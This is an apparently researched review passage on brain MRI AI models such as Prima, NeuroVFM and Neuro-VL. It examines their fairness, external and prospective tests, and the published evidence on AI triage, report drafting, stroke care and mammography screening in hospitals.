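A sample of 200 patients includes only about two with a condition that affects 1% of patients, so overall sensitivity depends mostly on common findings. If strokes made up 2% of a group's diagnoses, and Prima's sensitivity for stroke were 20 points lower in that group than in the rest, its overall sensitivity for the group would be only 0.4 points lower. The team looked at tumors, strokes and pediatric diagnoses separately, but apparently only to compare women with men.

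Another difficulty is that if the true sensitivity is 80%, the measured sensitivity in two samples of 200 patients with disease can easily differ by up to eight points by chance. Repeating the draw 20 times averages out some of this noise, but it can't add patients to a small group. The p-values also depend on the number of repetitions, so even a trivial gap would become statistically significant with thousands of rounds.

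The team treated differences of less than ten points as clinically unimportant, which seems too generous. If Prima detected 80% of cases overall but 71% in one group, it would miss 29 of every 100 cases in that group instead of 20, and the team would still count this as fair. The same tolerance applied to false positives, so a group could have a false positive rate of 19% instead of 10% and get almost twice as many false alarms.

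The labels also limit the fairness test. If Michigan's radiologists miss a disease more often in one group of patients, those missed cases are left out of the sensitivity calculation, and Prima can appear equally sensitive for every group. A better test would have several radiologists re-read a few hundred scans from each group, including enough strokes and hemorrhages to compare Prima's sensitivity on the diagnoses that are most harmful to miss.

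## Tests outside Michigan and in live hospital work

Prima found most of the tumors and strokes in four public collections of scans, but these tests did not measure false alarms. The same lab has since tested a newer model, NeuroVFM, on about a week of new scans at Michigan. With doctors checking its output, it caught 134 of 155 patients with critical findings. This result is encouraging for this kind of AI but is weak evidence about Prima.

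### Prima on public scans

External validation means testing a model on patients and scanners from institutions that did not supply its training data. Lyu and colleagues took a step toward this by testing their Michigan-trained classifiers, without adjustment, on four public collections. This is a realistic test of what a new hospital would receive. The following sensitivities come from their chart, with values matched to labels in the order they appear.

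| Collection | Condition | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Glioma | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Acute stroke collection | Large vessel stroke | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| NYUMets | Brain metastasis | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| UCSF-BMSR | Brain metastasis | 81.7% | 18.3% |

Lyu and colleagues described these rates as on par with Prima's results at Michigan, but they reported no false alarm rate for any of the collections.

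The missing number could greatly affect how many false alarms Prima raises. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have brain metastases and Prima detects 88% of them. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 92%, Prima would also flag 21% of the patients without metastases. If the AUROC were 85%, it would flag 39% of them at the same sensitivity. Among 1,000 patients, Prima would correctly flag 44 in either case, but it would raise about 200 false alarms in the first and 370 in the second. The team does not state which cut-off it used, so even the sensitivities are hard to compare with those of other models.

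The patients are also unusual. The UCSF collection comes from people having radiosurgery, a focused radiation treatment, for metastases their doctors already knew about. In a hospital, Prima would need to find disease among many normal scans and many similar-looking conditions, and these collections don't test that.

Prima's two metastasis results differ by almost seven points. The UCSF patients may have had smaller tumors, which Prima's thick slices could blur, or the scans may have differed in some other way. Whatever the cause, a hospital should not assume it will get the better result.

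Lyu and colleagues also used public data to test Prima on autism and dementia, where it matched or exceeded earlier specialized models. For these tests, they trained a new classifier on part of each collection and tested it on the rest. The results are good evidence that Prima's numerical summary of a scan contains useful information about the brain, but they do not show that the existing classifiers work at other hospitals, because each new classifier was trained and tested on patients from the same collection.

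Some of the team's other experiments hint at how Prima would perform with unfamiliar protocols. When the researchers removed all T1-weighted sequences, or all T2-weighted and FLAIR sequences, no diagnosis's AUROC fell by more than about three points, which is reassuring for hospitals that run shorter examinations. Prima performed worse on scans that cover only part of the head, such as close-ups of the pituitary gland. Lyu and colleagues think this is because the model encodes each block's position in the image but not in the brain. Prima also located strokes poorly in one patient whose scanner had interleaved two kinds of diffusion image in a single sequence.

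The Michigan team ran all of these tests itself. An independent group could run a better one with fairly little effort, since the code is public and Prima runs quickly. The most useful test would cover every brain MRI, including normal ones, from one year at a hospital that sent no scans to Michigan.

### NeuroVFM against Prima

Prima learned by matching scans with radiology reports, while NeuroVFM learned from images alone. During training, software hid about 85% of the blocks that make up each scan, according to the preprint by Kondepudi and colleagues, and the model predicted a numerical description of the hidden blocks from the visible ones. This method needs no reports, so the team could use every usable scan in the archive. The team also trained NeuroVFM on CT, which is more common than MRI in emergencies.

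*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared NeuroVFM with five other models. The test covered 156 diagnoses, 74 of them for MRI, and used 29,239 MRI and 21,054 CT studies from the same year as Prima's main test. For each model, the researchers froze the main network and trained the same type of small classifier on top. NeuroVFM had a mean AUROC of 92.5% on MRI and 92.7% on CT.

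| Compared with | What that model learned from | NeuroVFM's lead in AUROC points | Scans compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLIP | Michigan scans and reports | 0.98 | Apparently CT and MRI |
| NeuroMAE | Michigan scans | 1.55 | Apparently CT and MRI |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion ordinary images | 2.24 | Apparently CT and MRI |
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million captioned images from medical papers | 2.88 | Apparently CT and MRI |
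| Prima | Michigan MRI scans and reports | 3.87 | MRI only |

NeuroVFM's lead over Prima is substantial. It implies that Prima had a mean AUROC of about 88.6% in this test, which means that Prima ranked 11.4% of the pairs of patients wrongly. NeuroVFM ranked 7.5% wrongly, about a third fewer. Prima's score is also lower than the 90.1% in its own paper, even though the scans came from the same year. This test used a longer list of diagnoses and a different classifier, which is enough to change the result.

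Prima may be worse than DINOv3, which Meta trained on ordinary pictures, but the table can't establish this because NeuroVFM's leads over the other models appear to combine CT and MRI. Its lead over DINOv3 on MRI alone could be larger or smaller than 2.24 points. Kondepudi and colleagues also described the margins over DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP as the largest, although the margin over Prima is larger. A fair ranking would use only the MRI rows in their supplementary tables, which list results for individual diagnoses. In Prima's own paper, BiomedCLIP with a Michigan-trained classifier was about two points behind Prima.

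Learning from reports is probably not the main reason for Prima's deficit. HLIP, another model from the Michigan lab, also learned from reports and scored within a point of NeuroVFM. On MRI, NeuroVFM was significantly better than HLIP in only five of 18 disease categories, and HLIP was better for inflammatory disease. How Prima compresses images, or some other part of its design, may matter more.

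The study also reduces the concern that returning patients may have made Prima's main test too easy. Kondepudi and colleagues found that 34.7% of the patients in the MRI test also had scans in the training data. Removing these patients left overall performance and the ranking of the models largely unchanged. Prima's test covered the same year, so its overlap was probably similar and the effect on its mean AUROC probably small. The overlap could still matter for particular diagnoses, such as gliomas.

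### A week of new scans in January 2026

The same paper describes a silent prospective test, in which NeuroVFM's output was not used in patient care. The test covered all CT and MRI studies of the head, brain, face, neck and orbits (eye sockets) at Michigan's health system from 18 to 25 January 2026. Its aim was to find out whether AI-written reports contain enough information to identify patients with critical findings. Each study went through three steps.

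1. NeuroVFM, connected to the open language model Qwen3-14B, wrote a list of findings from the images.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared these findings with a list of critical findings from the American Society of Neuroradiology and flagged any report that might contain one.
3. Two doctors independently read each flagged report, together with the reason for the scan, and decided whether the case was urgent. A third doctor settled disagreements.

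The doctors did not know whether a report came from NeuroVFM, GPT-5 or a radiologist, and they judged the generated reports without looking at the scans. The correct answer for each study came from the radiologist's report.

| | Doctors judged urgent | Flagged, but doctors judged not urgent | Never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical finding | 134 | 0 | 21 | 155 |
| No critical finding | 13 | 40 | 947 | 1,000 |
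| Total | 147 | 40 | 968 | 1,155 |

Sensitivity was 86.5% (134 of 155; 95% confidence interval 81.0% to 91.6%), and specificity was 98.7% (987 of 1,000). Kondepudi and colleagues reported balanced accuracy as their main result, at 92.6%.

This figure makes the system look safer than it is, because it gives equal weight to a high specificity and a much lower sensitivity. The system missed about one in seven critical findings, a rate that would mean roughly 1,000 missed a year at Michigan. Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledged room for improvement if the system were to be used for autonomous screening.

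The doctors' review greatly improved specificity but did not change sensitivity. The software flagged 53 patients who had no critical finding, and the doctors dismissed 40 of them, which raised the positive predictive value from 72% to 91%. The doctors never saw the 21 missed cases. NeuroVFM had left the critical finding out of its report in those cases, so GPT-5 had nothing to flag. A hospital that sent the flags directly to a stroke team would have the same number of misses and four times as many false alarms.

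Using doctors in this way also takes time. They had to read 187 reports (16% of all studies), or more than 20 a day. Reading a short list of findings is much quicker than reading a scan, but someone would have to be available at night to do it.

All three doctors were co-authors who worked in neurosurgery, and none was a radiologist. Blinding limits the risk that they favored their own model, but doctors outside the project might be less willing to judge whether a case is urgent from a few lines of AI-written text.

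#### Errors in the counts

Kondepudi and colleagues report a total of 1,155 studies, with 601 MRI and 544 CT, but those two counts add up to 1,145. The larger total is probably right because it fits the counts of flagged and urgent cases. One wrong digit would explain the gap, such as 544 CT studies written instead of 554. The difference is less than 1% of the total, so it hardly affects the conclusions.

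The 99.9% sensitivity reported for the GPT-5 screening step also looks wrong. The team checked the reports GPT-5 had not flagged, found one urgent case and moved it to the flagged group. Missing one of 155 urgent cases would give a sensitivity of 99.4%. The 99.9% figure seems to be the share of unflagged reports that were not urgent. By either figure, the screening step worked well when the report it received was accurate.

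#### Comparison with GPT-5

The researchers also had GPT-5 write reports from the same scans and put those reports through the same steps. The balanced accuracy was 71.2%, and GPT-5 missed about half of the critical findings, almost four times as many as NeuroVFM.

GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because it accepts only a limited number of flat images. In an earlier comparison on stored scans from 300 studies, the team gave it every other slice, at reduced resolution, from at most 15 sequences per study. More images might not have helped much, because going from five sequences to 15 improved its accuracy only marginally. GPT-5 made errors in 20% of key findings in that comparison, and NeuroVFM in 10%. Both error rates are high for reports that a doctor might act on before seeing the scan.

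#### What a hospital could conclude

The January test is better evidence than any offline test because nobody could have tuned the model on scans that did not yet exist. It included every eligible patient, and critical findings were as common as they are in practice at Michigan, but that rate is high, at 13% of studies. If a small hospital found them in only 3% of studies, the positive predictive value after the doctors' review would fall from 91% to about 67%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. Without the doctors' review, it would be about 34%.

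The main results also combine CT and MRI, so they don't give NeuroVFM's sensitivity for brain MRI alone. Kondepudi and colleagues measured accuracy but not time. If a radiologist reads most emergency scans within minutes, a correct flag may save almost no time. The researchers could compare when each scan was flagged with when the radiologist first opened it or phoned the ordering doctor.

### Neuro-VL and general-purpose AI

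Neuro-VL, the lab's newest model, was trained on more data than either of the others. Zhao and colleagues collected 961,683 MRI and CT studies from 440,236 Michigan patients and trained the model on 911,506 of those studies. They then tested it on later Michigan scans and on 24 public datasets from 21 countries, a much broader external test than Prima's.

Most of the test was a set of 31,975 questions with fixed answer choices. The questions covered where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what disease it represents. Zhao and colleagues divided the results into 17 combinations of task and data source. Neuro-VL beat both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 on 16 of them, and NeuroVFM on all 17. Its average lead was 15.9 percentage points over GPT-5.4, 16.9 over Gemma 4 and 23.0 over NeuroVFM.

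These averages imply that GPT-5.4 beat NeuroVFM by about seven points, only months after NeuroVFM had easily beaten GPT-5. Improvements in OpenAI's models may partly explain the reversal. The format also contributed, because NeuroVFM can't answer questions. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer them from NeuroVFM's written findings, so GPT-5.4 had to guess about any detail the findings left out. In the January test, by contrast, the doctors needed a short list of the most important findings.

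The questions were also easier than clinical work in some ways. For public datasets with outlined lesions, the team used only lesions larger than the median. A question about where an abnormality is also reveals that there is one, whereas a radiologist has to notice it first. Writing a full report is more realistic, and Neuro-VL's advantage over GPT-5.4 on that task was smaller but still clear, with 2.4 wins for every loss. Another AI model chose the better report in each comparison. The team had checked that model's choices against those of three experts using reports on 200 studies, but Neuro-VL wrote none of those reports.

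#### Misleading prompts

Doctors often order a scan with a diagnosis in mind, and sometimes that diagnosis is wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether false assumptions in a scan request would mislead the models. They used 320 normal studies for one test and 246 studies of patients with a glioma or a stroke for the others. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
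|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral wording | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal scan, request assumes disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, request assumes disease in a particular place | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Glioma or stroke, request gives the right diagnosis | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Glioma or stroke, request gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 seems to have relied heavily on the information in the request. Its answers were almost perfect when the suggested diagnosis was correct and mostly wrong when the suggestion was incorrect. In one case, it read that the patient had a fever and reported an apparent collection of pus on a normal MRI. A doctor who used it to confirm a suspicion could easily get false reassurance.

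Neuro-VL was much harder to mislead, although a wrong diagnosis in the request still lowered its success rate by about five percentage points. The team had trained it on examples of correcting false assumptions, which partly explains its resistance. The test was therefore similar to its training, and real requests may mislead it in ways the team did not think of.

This matters for Prima too, because its more accurate version also uses the patient's history. Lyu and colleagues did not report what happens when that history points to the wrong disease. For example, Prima might miss a stroke in a patient whose order mentions only a known tumor. The researchers could test this fairly easily by pairing scans with other patients' histories.

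The neutral wording also gives a rough measure of false alarms, which Prima's public tests lacked. Neuro-VL described a significant abnormality in about 4% of normal studies. This rate is promising, but 320 studies are too few to cover the many harmless oddities that appear on brain scans.

#### Comparing scans over time

Neuro-VL can compare a new scan with an old one, an important ability that Prima lacks. On 734 pairs of studies, it described changes correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. It judged the course of the disease correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5.4.

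Neuro-VL was less good at measuring tumors. Its estimates of their dimensions were off by 7 to 9 mm on average. If a tumor grows from 20 to 25 mm, the doctor may well want to change the treatment, but that growth is smaller than Neuro-VL's typical error, so a radiologist would still have to measure the tumor.

### Other hospitals and poorer images

Models that do equally well at one hospital can differ greatly at another. Kondepudi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize Alzheimer's disease using ADNI, a public research collection. They then tested the classifiers on two other collections without further training. The table shows the AUROC.

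| Test collection | NeuroVFM | HLIP |
|---|---|---|
| AIBL | 93.5% | 76.2% |
| OASIS-1 | 88.1% | 69.1% |

NeuroVFM and HLIP were less than a point apart on Michigan's scans, but NeuroVFM led by 17 to 19 points here. Radiology reports often don't mention Alzheimer's disease, so a model that learned from reports may have learned little about it. Prima also learned from reports and could have the same weakness, but HLIP's score doesn't show what Prima's would be. HLIP did better than NeuroVFM on most tasks in CQ500, a small collection of head CT scans whose labels closely match the wording of reports.

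Both models lost five to seven points between AIBL and OASIS-1, so the same classifier can perform quite differently in two groups of patients with the same disease. Kondepudi and colleagues also found that NeuroVFM's performance held up across scanner makers, magnet strengths and medical centers, but those comparisons used scans in Michigan's archive. Hospitals that refer patients to Michigan may resemble it more than hospitals elsewhere do.

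Image quality can vary even within one hospital, because patients move during long scans and metal implants distort the picture. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) uses controlled experiments to test how such defects affect the numerical summaries that several models, including NeuroVFM, produce. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of image quality, because the patient and the disease stay the same. But a change in the summary matters clinically only if it changes the diagnosis or the urgency. A similar test for Prima should compare its 52 diagnosis scores before and after adding blur or noise, especially for strokes and hemorrhages. Confused or very ill patients struggle to lie still, so the most urgent scans may often be among those with the poorest image quality.

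Other groups are already building on these models or developing alternatives. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) describes a system that classifies brain tumors using MRI summaries from NeuroVFM. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) introduces Neuro-JEPA, which was trained on about 1.55 million MRI sequences from 282,693 patients of a large health system. On public datasets, its AUROC was 5.8% to 7.6% higher than that of existing models.

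Neuro-JEPA was trained only on T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR sequences. These are the most common types, so the model is probably easier to transfer between hospitals. However, doctors look for a fresh stroke mainly on diffusion-weighted images, and for small bleeds on other specialized sequences. A lead on public datasets therefore doesn't make Neuro-JEPA a better choice for emergencies.

### Which model a hospital would choose now

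Accuracy alone would give a hospital starting a trial in December 2026 little reason to choose Prima. The choice depends on what the hospital wants the model to do.

| | Prima | NeuroVFM | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | MRI | MRI and CT | MRI and CT |
| Output | Scores for diagnosis, urgency and referral | Diagnosis scores, or a list of findings with a language model | Full reports and answers to questions |
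| Comparison with earlier scans | No | No | Yes |
| Tests on public data | Sensitivity for three diseases, plus autism and dementia | Eight benchmarks | 24 datasets |
| Silent prospective test | None in its paper | About one week, at Michigan | Planned |

NeuroVFM has the strongest evidence for flagging urgent cases, because the lab has tested it on new scans with all the steps a hospital would need. Neuro-VL looks better for drafting reports, but a model that writes text can make more kinds of mistakes than one that gives scores, and Neuro-VL's study with clinicians was still under way in November.

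Prima still has practical advantages. It runs on modest hardware, its scores are easier to check against a cut-off than a paragraph of text, and its license is less restrictive. Michigan released NeuroVFM under a license that forbids commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to sell it. Lyu and colleagues released Prima under the MIT license, although only for investigational use.

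A hospital that chose Prima could not rely on the January results, because the 86.5% sensitivity was measured for a combination of NeuroVFM, a language model, GPT-5 and three doctors. Prima doesn't write findings for GPT-5 to screen, so the hospital would need a cut-off for Prima's urgency score instead. The January test can't show how many critical findings that cut-off would miss. Even if Prima and NeuroVFM had the same overall sensitivity, they might miss different patients. For example, one might overlook a small hemorrhage that the other detects.

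The same problem arises when a developer updates a model. Neuro-VL has a larger training set and better test results than NeuroVFM, but it could still be worse at detecting a particular emergency. The Michigan lab could find out by running Prima, NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL on the same new scans and comparing which critical findings each one misses. It already has the 155 cases from January, which are more recent than the training data of all three models.

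## What imaging AI has done in hospitals that already use it

Whether accurate AI helps a hospital depends largely on what the hospital uses it for. Software that drafts reports has made radiologists somewhat faster, and AI in breast screening has reduced the amount of human reading by up to 44%. Worklist prioritization, the use that suits Prima best, has had weaker results. In one large study, AI alerts did not speed up reports on brain hemorrhages. In another, prioritization sped up chest X-ray reports but did not lead to earlier diagnoses.

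### What reordering a queue can do

Suppose one radiologist starts the day with 20 scans, two of them urgent, and each scan takes 15 minutes to read. That reading time is reasonable. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* cites a 2022 neuroradiology survey in which the median answer was that a radiologist could safely read 32 CT or MRI examinations in a full day, which is 15 minutes each over eight hours.

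If a radiologist reads 20 scans in order of arrival, at 15 minutes each, the two urgent ones could be anywhere in the queue and are finished after 157.5 minutes on average. If AI moves both to the front, they are finished after 15 and 30 minutes, an average of 22.5. The other 18 are finished 15 minutes later on average, and the average for all 20 stays at 157.5.

| Situation | Urgent scan, flagged | Urgent scan, not flagged | All scans the radiologist reads |
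|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, no AI | – | 157.5 min | 157.5 min |
| AI flags both urgent scans | 22.5 min | – | 157.5 min |
| AI flags one and misses one | 15 min | 165 min | 157.5 min |
| AI flags one, misses one and raises four false alarms | 45 min | 195 min | 157.5 min |
| No AI triage, but each scan takes 12 minutes | – | 126 min | 126 min |
| No AI triage, but five scans need no radiologist | – | 120 min | 120 min |

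Prioritization redistributes waiting. Only faster reading or fewer human reads adds capacity, as in the last two rows.

An urgent scan that the AI misses waits longer than it would have without AI, because the scans the AI flags are read first. The extra wait is 7.5 minutes if there are no false alarms and 37.5 minutes if there are four. This matters for Prima, which would probably raise many false alarms.

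In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used queueing theory to model a real department, where scans arrive all day and several radiologists share the work. They found that triage saves more time in a busy, short-staffed department. This makes sense, because triage can only save time when scans are waiting to be read.

Small changes in staffing can determine whether AI triage saves any time. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compares measured and predicted time savings for CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs. In the prediction model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduced the saving to almost nothing. Outside working hours, the tool would have saved nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist and a slightly different arrival rate. A triage tool could therefore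 stop saving a hospital time from one year to the next, even if the software doesn't change.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) introduces a free simulator for hospitals that run several triage tools. Patients whose condition one of the tools can detect may wait less, while others in the same queue can wait longer. If a hospital already used AI to find hemorrhages on CT and the same radiologists read its MRIs, the MRIs flagged by Prima would compete with the flagged CTs for their attention.

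### Prioritization for hemorrhages and chest X-rays

Software that looks for brain hemorrhages on CT is the closest established equivalent to the automatic alerts that Hollon described for Prima. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), Savage, Tanwar and colleagues compared two periods in 2021 at a single center, with 9,954 head CTs in total. Radiologists worked without AI in the first period. In the second, a pop-up window notified them of likely bleeding. The product came from the company Aidoc, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

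Mean turnaround time for scans with bleeding was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy did not improve either. Radiologists caught 98.6% of hemorrhages without AI and 98.9% with it, and their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%.

These radiologists had little room to improve because they were neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists who rarely missed a bleed. About one scan in five showed bleeding, so they probably also expected to find it. Savage and colleagues measured the time to the report, so their results would not show whether the alerts led radiologists to phone the ordering doctor sooner.

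Other hospitals have reported large gains. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a narrative review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a hemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. Most of those scans had probably not been marked as urgent before, since the median wait was more than eight hours. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a hospital where the average stay of patients with brain hemorrhages fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after it introduced AI triage. That was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

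These results seem compatible. Triage adds little where doctors already suspect a hemorrhage and someone is ready to read the scan, but it can help when a dangerous finding is unexpected. Many brain MRIs are planned outpatient scans, and the average report at Michigan takes more than two days. Using Prima to reorder the worklist would probably help most when one of those scans shows an unexpected hemorrhage or abscess.

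The largest randomized test of prioritization was the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analyzed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five NHS hospital organizations. They randomly assigned each working day to have AI prioritization on or off. Radiologists could see the AI's markings on all days, so the trial isolated the effect of prioritization.

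| Median time from X-ray | Prioritization off | Prioritization on |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The trial included 558 patients with lung cancer, and its results are consistent with a time to diagnosis anywhere from 17% shorter to 16% longer. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the 13 hours saved on the report are few compared with the six weeks it takes to reach a diagnosis.

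AI flags may also have delayed reports on X-rays from hospital wards by moving X-rays from general practitioners ahead of them. The trial counted only the general practitioners' X-rays, so it did not measure any such delays.

Woznitza explained the result in a news release from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," he said. The national pathway recommends a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray, but only 172 patients had one.

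An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT that day, which cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32. A hospital that wants Prima's referral suggestions to speed up care would probably need to reserve clinic appointments for the patients Prima flags.

### Stroke care

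Minutes matter more in stroke, because brain tissue keeps dying until doctors reopen the blocked artery. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a comparison in which AI detection of large blocked arteries shortened the time from CT scan to team notification by 22 minutes. The time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 23 minutes.

*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports a similar gain from routine use of the program Brainomix 360 Stroke. For patients who first arrived at a smaller stroke center, the time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 120 minutes to 99. Patients did not recover measurably better, but the study was retrospective and probably too small to detect a benefit from saving 21 minutes.

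A much larger trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, did find better outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 77 Chinese hospitals to use a decision support system or provide usual care, and enrolled 21,603 patients with ischemic stroke. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing et al., 2026) reports that within three months, 2.9% of patients in the decision support group and 3.9% in the usual care group had a new stroke or heart attack, or died of vascular disease. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly between the groups.

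The system combined AI analysis of scans with a classification of the stroke's cause and advice on treatment, and the advice may account for most of the benefit. Patients could enter the trial up to seven days after their symptoms began, when the time for emergency treatment had usually passed. The main benefit was preventing further events, which depends on giving the right drugs. But overall adherence to recommended care rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, which seems a small change to explain a 26% reduction in events.

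Many of the scans were probably brain MRIs, since *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* uses measurements of damaged brain tissue from 14,949 of the trial's patients. According to BMJ Group, Chinese public bodies funded most of the work, along with a company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology. The trial is the best evidence in this section that a system containing brain-imaging AI can help patients. However, the most useful part of that system was probably its treatment recommendations, and Prima recommends specialists, not treatments.

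### Drafting reports

AI that drafts reports could directly let radiologists report more scans, because they would edit a draft instead of dictating the whole report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested this in live clinical work at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, and published the results in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. Their model drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray, and radiologists could open the draft in their usual reporting software.

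The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the drafts. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, so a radiologist could finish about 18% more reports per hour. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no such change over the same months.

Using AI drafts did not appear to lower the quality of reports. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and rated the two groups about equally for accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 reports written with AI and 16 written without it.

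This is good evidence of a modest saving, but the study was not randomized. Fewer than 30 radiologists took part, and they chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often on straightforward X-rays. The total saving is also a little unclear, because Huang and colleagues report more than 63 hours, but multiplying 29.4 seconds by 11,980 reports gives about 98 hours. The 29.4-second average came from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between radiologists, which may explain the gap.

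Northwestern also ran a silent test of its model's alerts, much like the NeuroVFM test at Michigan. The model checked X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Among 97,651 X-rays, it flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria. The flags were available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes.

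A live alert would therefore have saved less than half an hour in a typical case, but a few patients could have gained much more. An emergency department sent one patient home with a large pneumothorax and called them back six hours later. Another patient's team noticed the problem only after 11 hours, when the patient's oxygen level fell. Averages may understate the value of AI alerts if most of the benefit goes to a few patients like these.

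A study from Singapore reports a far larger effect than Northwestern's. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, and then report them again four weeks later with AI prioritization and a tool that filled in a report template. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and mean turnaround time fell from 876 minutes to 82.

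The turnaround figure is hard to interpret. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so the figure doesn't show how long patients waited. The first session used live worklists and the second used a saved set of X-rays, which may account for much of the difference. The radiologists had also seen every X-ray before, and different software timed the two sessions.

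The reduction in reporting time is more believable, but it may not be safe. With AI, the median reporting time for X-rays in the normal category was 12 seconds. An experienced radiologist may be able to confirm that a chest X-ray is normal in that time, but the researchers did not test whether accuracy suffered.

Across medical imaging, AI often saves clinicians time, but not reliably. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a systematic review, includes 33 studies of how long clinicians took to complete a task. AI reduced the time in 22 of them, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 13, and eight found no reduction. Many of the studies didn't describe how they measured time.

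### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence that AI can reduce workload safely comes from mammography, X-ray imaging of the breast. European programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, AI in the Swedish MASAI trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

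*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. This is a demanding test because it counts cancers that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked.

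| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevented any. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI. The confidence interval extended to an increase of 18%, so AI narrowly met that standard. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centers and the government funded the trial.

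An earlier analysis of 80,033 women in the trial found that AI reduced screen reading by 44.3%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The same article cites a Danish program where reading fell by 33.5% and the number of women called back for more tests fell by 20.5%.

These savings come from removing second readings. Cutting two readings per mammogram by 44.3% leaves about 1.1 (2 × 0.557), so a radiologist still looked at every image. Hospitals normally have one radiologist interpret a brain MRI, so the MASAI approach would not reduce the number of readings. Reducing it would require letting AI clear some scans alone, which MASAI did not test.

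The improvement in detection is less certain than the reduction in workload. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomized trial, with one AI system in one country, has shown an increase in detection.

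### Trusting AI too much or too little

AI can be accurate and still make a radiologist's decisions worse. In the best-known experiment on this, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of them wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

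| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Researchers call this tendency automation bias. The effect was large, even among experts, but the setting was artificial. The first ten suggestions were all deliberately correct to build trust, and nearly a third of the rest were wrong.

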